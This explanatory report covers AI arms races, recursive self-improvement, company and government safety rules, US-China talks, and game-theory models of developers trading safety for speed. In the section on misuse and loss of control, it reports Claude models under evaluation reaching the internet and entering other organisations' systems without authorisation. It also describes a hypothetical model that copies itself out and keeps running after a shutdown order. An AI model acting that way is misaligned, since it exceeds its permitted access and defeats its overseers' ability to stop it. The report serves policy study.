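# Arms races and recursive self-improvement as reasons for ethical rules on AI

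## The two concerns and the rules they prompted

Ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on two concerns. One is that companies or states will neglect safety as they compete to build the most capable systems. The other is that AI systems will help build better AI systems, which will then do the same work better, until the technology advances too fast for people to control it or stop others from misusing it. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI).

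Both concerns shaped a rule that Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, announced on November 30, 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier (the most capable AI at the time), the company will not use that model in research meant to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and called the wait an experiment, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

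The wait exists because of RSI, and it prevents a new model from starting work on its successor the day it is finished. The race probably influenced its length. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), interpreted the difference between that and the actual wait as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep pace. Constantin quotes Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which also suggests that the race mattered, since even a six-week delay is large compared with that lead.

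### How developers make a frontier model

Every frontier model requires computing power, data, algorithms and researchers. The model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers don't program its abilities by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the network through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, or mathematical answers that a program can check. Finally, developers add filters, web access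 and other tools, and deploy the system.

That use may be entirely internal, since a company can use a new model in its own laboratory long before releasing it. Anthropic's waiting period restricts one internal use, research aimed at improving later models, but does not restrict the date of public release.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations try. In the United States the main developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and Nvidia supplies many of the chips. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Developers who are behind can follow more cheaply through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation cannot push the frontier forward by itself, but it spreads advanced abilities, even from closed models.

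Until recently people did nearly all of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides it into engineering (writing code, running the machines, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting them). By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In one case, tens of thousands of training jobs began failing after a routine upgrade, and an engineer handed the problem to Claude with little explanation. In about two hours Claude found the one debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. This would normally take two or three days.

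Research has moved more slowly, but Anthropic has given a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. In September the company reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that "leading" here means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. So AI already does much of the work of making AI, though people still decide which work is worth doing.

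### Misuse, accident and loss of control

AI can do harm in several quite different ways, and guidelines often run them together.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives an example of how easily a useful system can be adapted for misuse. In 2022, researchers took a drug-design system that penalised toxic molecules and changed it to reward them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. This was a demonstration, but someone who intended harm could have made the same change.

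An accident is harm that nobody intended. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models under evaluation reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Loss of control goes further, in that AI systems act against their overseers' intentions and the overseers cannot stop them. There is no generally accepted real case, but a hypothetical one would be a model that copies itself to computers outside the company and keeps running after staff order it to shut down. Anthropic's four incidents would have counted as loss of control if nobody had been able to end them. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the abilities for such a scenario but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision.

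The differences matter because a remedy for one risk may do nothing for another. When Anthropic announced its waiting period, it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Holding back a release keeps the model away from criminals but doesn't affect a model already in use inside the company, where self-improvement would happen. The waiting period doesn't protect against criminals once the model is on sale.

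Official texts are often less careful to separate malicious use from loss of control. A single provision of a US accord of September 2026 calls for companies to monitor both the "alignment" of their models (whether they behave as their makers intend) and the risk of biological and chemical threats. Bengio and colleagues separate the two concerns, but they place loss of control under "malfunctions", beside ordinary errors such as made-up facts and faulty code.

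Hendrycks and colleagues list an "AI race" as a fourth source of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, organisational accidents and rogue AI, and call it a structural cause. The label is useful because any harm from a race would be indirect. A race gives developers reasons to test less and release sooner, which may make misuse, accidents and loss of control more likely.

### Four kinds of rule

Rules meant to address these dangers differ most in what happens to someone who ignores them.

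Declarations of principle are not binding. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at a summit in Britain in 2023, recognised that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, but it did not require developers to change anything. Such declarations can still influence later rules, because rule-makers borrow their wording. The same summit also led governments to commission the *International AI Safety Report*.

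A company safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework can bind the company's own staff and gives outsiders something to hold the company to, but the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to stop training if a model crossed a danger threshold before the right protections were ready. Semafor reported that the company dropped this promise, and that an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic describes its safety goals as "not hard commitments", though it says it will publicly grade its progress on them. The retreat was limited, however. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research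 group on AI governance, stresses that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards.

Voluntary government accords put a company's promise on record with a state. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained commitments from 15 US companies, and Apple joined them the following July, as The White House (2024) announced. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino sets out its four layers:

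- controls inside the company on what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord creates no legal duty, although its terms are demanding on paper. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reduces the terms to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

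Competition between states helps explain why the government asked for so little. The US strategy on AI is titled "Winning the Race" (House Science Committee, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026). In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on frontier models because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). He later signed an order under which cooperation is voluntary.

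Only law can force an unwilling company to act, through regulators, courts and fines. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in AI remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are the best-known examples. A measure's binding force also depends on whom it covers and how long it lasts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied mainly to government bodies and is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

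Under ordinary liability law, an AI company that fails to take reasonable care may have to pay for the resulting harm, but only after the damage is done. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei has asked Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and powers to pace the frontier as a whole. OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary version of a rule that Amodei, its chief executive, wants every competitor to face.

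### From 1965 to 2026

Concern about self-improving machines is much older than the machines.

- **1965:** The British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could improve its own design and soon surpass people. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the present debate to him.
- **2000s and 2010s:** Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, developed the idea of RSI. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of teams that trade safety for speed.
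- **2017:** Researchers and executives met at Asilomar, California, and drew up principles that covered both racing and self-improvement.
- **2023:** An open letter in March called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The Bletchley summit followed in November.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement, and urged a pause across the industry, as Fortune (2026) reported.
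- **September 2026:** Amodei and several other AI executives called for slower development. The White House accord followed at the end of the month.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic, having said that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, announced the 14-day wait.

### What is in dispute

How much weight these rules deserve depends on three questions. The most basic is whether the concerns behind them are justified, that is, whether competition leads developers to cut safety work, and whether AI that improves AI would escape control. People who accept both concerns still draw opposite conclusions. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thinks a leading company can get its rivals to adopt better practices. Mowshowitz replies that a company has to race in order to lead, which makes its rivals race faster too.

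People disagree about how near the risks are. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks Anthropic's figures show research getting closer to full autonomy. Scribner (2026) reports in *What "RSI" means and why some fear it* that others think the same figures show little more than automated coding. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote of a "hype train" in a remark quoted by Scientific American.

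The remaining question is what the rules do about either danger, when most of them are promises that the companies themselves can withdraw.

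## What counts as an arms race in AI

People use "AI race" for several different contests, including military competition and competition between companies for customers. The type of contest affects how dangerous it is and who could stop it.

In an arms race, identifiable rival states build up military capability in response to each other. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a textbook case. In 1909 British ministers argued over whether to order four new battleships or six, then ordered eight because the Admiralty feared that Germany was speeding up its own programme.

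In an arms race, each side builds in response to the other, which is the easiest part of the definition to overlook. Two countries can both spend heavily on a technology for reasons of their own, so it helps to ask whether either would build less if the other stopped.

In a commercial race, firms compete to reach a capability or a market first. Losing can ruin a company, but it doesn't expose a country to attack. A race to a single finish line has a winner, as the race to the Moon did. Most arms races have no finish line, and a state can be fairly safe in second place if it keeps enough weapons to deter an attack. When only first place counts, competitors have more reason to take risks. Ordinary technological competition between countries or firms has no finish line and no military threat, and several competitors can gain at once.

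These distinctions affect the remedy. One government can regulate all the firms in its territory, but no higher authority can regulate rival states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race to the bottom on safety is therefore much harder to control between countries than within one.

A race with a military stake also brings a risk of war. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, so two of them might both expect to win. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state that was losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Rendall and colleagues also consider whether a state would attack a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive lead in AI. They see reasons for doubt,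 since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss the most powerful AI as science fiction. But they think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

### Four contests

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, come closest to the classic pattern of an arms race. In August 2023 the US Defense Department announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, said it would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon's 2022 report on the Chinese military described a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps find weak points in US forces and direct strikes at them. The Pentagon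 has an interest in making Chinese plans sound threatening, but China's own 2019 defence white paper also discussed "intelligentised" warfare. Each side is preparing for the other, so "arms race" is a fair description.

Investment in AI is harder to classify. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and about $9 billion in China. These figures exclude Chinese state funding, but a gap that wide suggests that US companies are not simply matching Chinese spending. They build data centres because they expect customers, and they would probably keep building if China stopped. Most AI investment is commercial or ordinary technological competition. Advanced chips are the main exception, because the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, largely on military grounds.

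American laboratories are in a commercial race. They know who their rivals are and respond to them quickly, as Anthropic did when it retreated from its promise to pause. But Anthropic and OpenAI do not threaten each other with force, and Congress could regulate both without China's agreement. Both can still sell to the military, and their competition can speed up an arms race between states.

The remaining case is a contest to reach superintelligence first, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The argument for treating this as an arms race is one that Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the "dominance doctrine". It has several steps:

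- AI systems become able to do most or all AI research themselves.
- Whoever gets there first then improves faster than everyone else, so even a small lead keeps growing.
- The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate.
- It can then disarm its rivals at little cost, or threaten to, and stop their AI programmes for good.

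If all of this is right, and the leader can control what it has built, the contest has a finish line and an enormous military stake. Amadori and colleagues contrast this view with an "extinction doctrine", in which nobody keeps control of superintelligence and so no country wins. In a third view, the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over a great deal of human work but never gives one state the power to defeat all the others, so the contest has no finish line.

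The military step is also open to doubt. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Other analysts expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it brings a lasting advantage. The claim that a decisive lead is possible is therefore a disputed forecast. Whether the United States and China are already racing for such a lead is a separate question, because governments can pursue one even if it is impossible.

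### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, largely rejects the common claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to secure lasting dominance. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which he circulated in 2025, he concluded that this narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. However, Amadori and colleagues quote him as accepting that AI might at some point let a leader hold its advantage indefinitely.

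Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view of China, partly based on his work. They find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. Secrecy can itself be a clue, as it was in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because they had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, by contrast, have published many of their models for anyone to download. China could still have a hidden state programme, but this openness would be odd if it were racing to be the only country with a decisive technology.

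Some of the people who tell this story may also gain from it. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has privileged information and an interest in competitive policies. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has written in favour of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Some of these people probably believe what they say, and their interest in the claim doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from China itself.

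The race between US companies is real, even if the race with China is partly a fiction. Amodei says that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. President Trump puts the US lead over China at "a lot", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both men have reasons to exaggerate the lead, and a lag in chips need not mean an equal lag in models. But if they are even roughly right, another American company is more likely than a Chinese one to overtake an American laboratory next year.

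However, there is strong evidence that China and the United States are serious rivals in AI. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In early 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). Its armed forces are preparing to use AI against the United States, as described above. US officials have been more explicit. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work.

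Little of this shows that Beijing is pursuing superintelligence. A country can want the best AI industry in the world, and AI in its weapons, without expecting one breakthrough to decide the whole competition. Chinese talk of a race doesn't necessarily show that aim either. Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington feared losing its advantage in the global AI race. Their evidence was that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, which suggests they had in mind a contest for markets and influence.

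Alibaba is a better counterexample. Amadori and colleagues list it among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence, so the ambition is not purely American. But this is one company's goal, not a state programme. On the public evidence, there is an arms race in military AI and a broad rivalry in the rest of the technology, but much less support for the claim that China is racing for a decisive lead through superintelligence.

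### How belief in a race can create one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of being in one and of somebody winning it. They argue that talk of a race can do harm even when nobody is racing, because it makes rivals less willing to cooperate and leaves less room for careful debate. Such talk can also start a real race.

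AI competition can follow a pattern that political scientists call a security dilemma. Suppose US leaders believe that China is racing, and respond by funding more AI and cutting off China's supply of chips. They may regard this as defence, but Chinese leaders can't be sure of that, so they speed up their own work. US leaders then treat the Chinese effort as proof that they were right. The original fear can start this cycle even if it has little basis. In 1909, the British Admiralty feared that Germany would speed up its battleship building. Germany did not, but Britain still built all eight of the battleships it had planned in response.

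AI may be especially prone to this. Its capabilities are hard to measure from outside, so a cautious government has to guess how advanced a rival's AI is, and the possibility of sudden self-improvement makes it dangerous to guess too low. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the narrative of a race takes hold. They warn that the United States could then lose the race, provoke a war or contribute to a loss of control over AI. Losing control would harm every country, including the one in the lead.

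Chips are the best place to look for such a loop. When Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026, they could point to repeated loosening of US export controls as a sign that the government was not consistently racing. For example, it had allowed sales to China of the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. But in mid-November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne reported that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Bessent saw few orders for it because the Chinese were trying to build their own.

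China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips before 2022, so its efforts since then are only partly a response to US pressure. US export controls probably made an existing goal more urgent.

Talk of a race seems to have had less effect than chip controls. US officials and advisers have talked openly about racing China since at least 2024, yet by Rendall and colleagues' own account China had not visibly joined a race to superintelligence by October 2026. China may be responding slowly or in secret, but the evidence that talk alone can start this race is still weak. The argument that talk can start a race is stronger when the talk leads to policies that visibly affect the other side.

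### Talks between the two governments

States can cooperate even during a real arms race. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share AI safety research with its rivals in the same way, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI.

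The talks of 2026 have been more modest. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and announced new channels for dialogue, but specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising these were. Officials planned further talks on AI for September, with Bessent leading the US side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected them to begin by defining basic terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

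During Xi's three-day visit to Washington later that month, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, the term Trump prefers, and China's State Council on an "AI Dialogue". The two sides also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

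Trump ruled out going much further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters on September 26, according to Al Jazeera. He also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Three days later, the day he signed the White House accord, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

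Bessent sounded more willing in a speech on November 10, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their positions had hardly moved. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

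Bessent said on November 20 that both leaders wanted people involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes further than the understanding that President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But an attack by a drone that picks its own target in the middle of a battle might not count as "major", and such weapons are where the two countries most clearly have an arms race.

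Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements also did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a channel that works well would only help the two governments manage an emergency. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow did the same for nuclear crises, and both sides went on building missiles. Nothing Trump and Xi have announced limits how fast either country develops AI. They are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

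## How competition can lead developers to cut safety work

Competition can make AI more dangerous even if nobody wants that result. Safety work takes time, staff and computing power, and a developer that spends them on safety may lose to one that doesn't. If the less careful developer's system then fails badly, both may suffer. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this problem, which help to show when competition makes AI more dangerous.

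### A model of safety traded for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. In it, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its talent and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

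The winner's safety level, s, is also its chance of success, so a winner with s = 0.7 has a 70% chance of building an AI that works and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds the rival's win. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

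Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader's safety then depends on whether the runner-up wants to overtake:

- To beat a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ.
- If the runner-up stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, so the runner-up's expected payoff is (1 − e)s.
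- The two options are equally good when s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s = Δ/e.

If the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, the runner-up gains by overtaking. Safety also can't exceed 1, so the leader chooses min(1, Δ/e), the smaller of the two numbers. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result, though they explain the runner-up's reasoning in words, without the algebra.

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the runner-up could beat a completely safe leader with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning that way is worth about 0.8 to the runner-up, compared with 0.5 for staying behind, so it cuts its precautions. The leader cuts its own slightly in response, and this continues until the leader's safety reaches 0.4. The runner-up would then have to drop to 0.2 to win, and winning would be worth 0.2, the same as staying behind. The result is a 60% chance of disaster.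 If enmity is 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

This leaves both teams worse off. With an enmity of 0.5, complete safety would give them payoffs of 1 and 0.5, but they end up with 0.4 and 0.2. The leader can't choose complete safety because it can't rely on the runner-up to hold back.

A bigger lead or less enmity would reduce the risk of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies one way to reduce enmity, in which every firm promises to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner must donate half, and the firms regard those donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. In the example above, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 36%. The promise only works if firms trust the winner to pay, and the winner may be powerful enough to refuse.

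### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what they know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that talent and resources matter more than cutting corners. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
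| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because a team that cuts its precautions suffers the consequences only if it wins, and it seldom wins against many rivals. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and an extra competitor makes a weak team less likely to win.

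Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing, because a team that finds a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. This might seem to support secrecy between AI laboratories.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, show that the argument rests on an extreme assumption in the original model, that the team with even a tiny advantage is certain to win. Real research involves luck, so a small cut in safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning. They find that when luck matters more, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. They also let the losers' systems cause harm, which makes the race more dangerous because losers tend to be weaker teams that take more risks, and because each team can rely on the others'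 precautions instead of its own.

Their version seems closer to AI development, where no company knows whether it will lose first place by testing for an extra week. The case for secrecy is therefore weak, but the basic incentive to cut safety work remains.

### When rules help and when they do harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the AI race using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most. The race lasts for many rounds, with a small reward in each round and a large prize at the end. Some players always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

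Safe players pay a cost in every round. Unsafe players move v times as fast, but they risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. The probability of this setback is p for players who are unsafe throughout. If a regulator catches unsafe players, they earn nothing for that round.

When the race is short and the final prize is worth far more than everything else, the results depend on two thresholds. If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives v times as fast but is lost with probability p. The group therefore does better with safety when v(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/v. If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, this threshold is 33%.

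But safe behaviour only spreads when p > 1 − 1/(3v), which is 78% at the same speed. The 3 comes from how players share the prize. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, for a total of one and a half prizes. A safe player gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, so its total is half a prize, a third as much.

Regulation therefore has different effects at different levels of risk:

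- **Above 78%:** players choose safety anyway, so rules change nothing.
- **Between 33% and 78%:** everyone would do better if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Rules help here.
- **Below 33%:** the group gains from taking risks, so rules that enforce safety do harm.

In a long race, the rewards in each round matter more than the distant prize, and safe strategies usually win. Han and colleagues find that players in such races can be too cautious, and that encouraging them to take more risks may be better.

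The claim that rules do harm depends heavily on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues average the payoffs of the players, so a 30% chance of disaster can look worth taking. That may be a fair way to judge a start-up that risks only its own money, but not a race in which a disaster could kill people who never entered it. The results do not change when a setback also hurts the other racers, but they still leave out harm to the public.

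### Can rivals slow down together?

In September 2026, Amodei and other AI executives called for a slowdown known as "pacing", which limits the speed of AI progress so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether profit-seeking firms could do this without being forced to by a government.

In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

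The logic is easiest to see if the risk is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is more, because it also loses ground. This produces three outcomes:

- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is more profitable even for the two firms together, and they can't sustain permanent pacing.
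- When λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, each firm will pace if it expects the other to pace, and race if it expects the other to race.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not, since a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

In one illustration, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. A firm whose rival never slows down gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. So it races, although both firms would prefer to slow down together.

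In the middle range, firms can hold each other to an agreement to pace development by threatening to race forever if the other breaks it. But a firm can't respond to a breach until it sees it, and a rival that races in secret before releasing its models builds a lead that the firm can't easily undo. If the delay before release is too long, the agreement fails. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the AI testing nonprofit METR, inside the companies.

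Information makes the race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model but usually makes it more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. This is because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other and so can use information to enforce a promise. AI companies compete over many AI models and many years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better.

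The threat of a disaster, however large, may not be enough to make firms cooperate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that hits every player alike, so the loss cancels out when each player decides when to deploy, and its size has no deterrent effect. A firm will slow down out of fear of a disaster only if it thinks its own restraint will make the disaster less likely.

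*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms in the model, all of them keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

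Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner. It increases the risk in a crowded market but can reduce it when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work as well as move faster. Government limits on chips could therefore increase the risk if only two or three firms are competing.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Competing laboratories have two reasons to go too fast. Each laboratory wants to win the market, and it bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the two reasons separately.

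Gan models three laboratories during the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time but prolongs exposure to a dangerous system. Gan takes the starting figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

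| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer helps win the market | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan then calculates how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept the delay. The threshold is 0.25 percentage points under a common rule and about 8.3 points for a racing laboratory. Of the racing laboratory's threshold, 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience for profits, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to others, and 7.5 from competition for the market.

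The contest's share of the total risk is harder to determine. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule disappears. If he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates, the contest explains only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the laboratories' failure to count all the danger multiply each other's effects. The average of the two estimates is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

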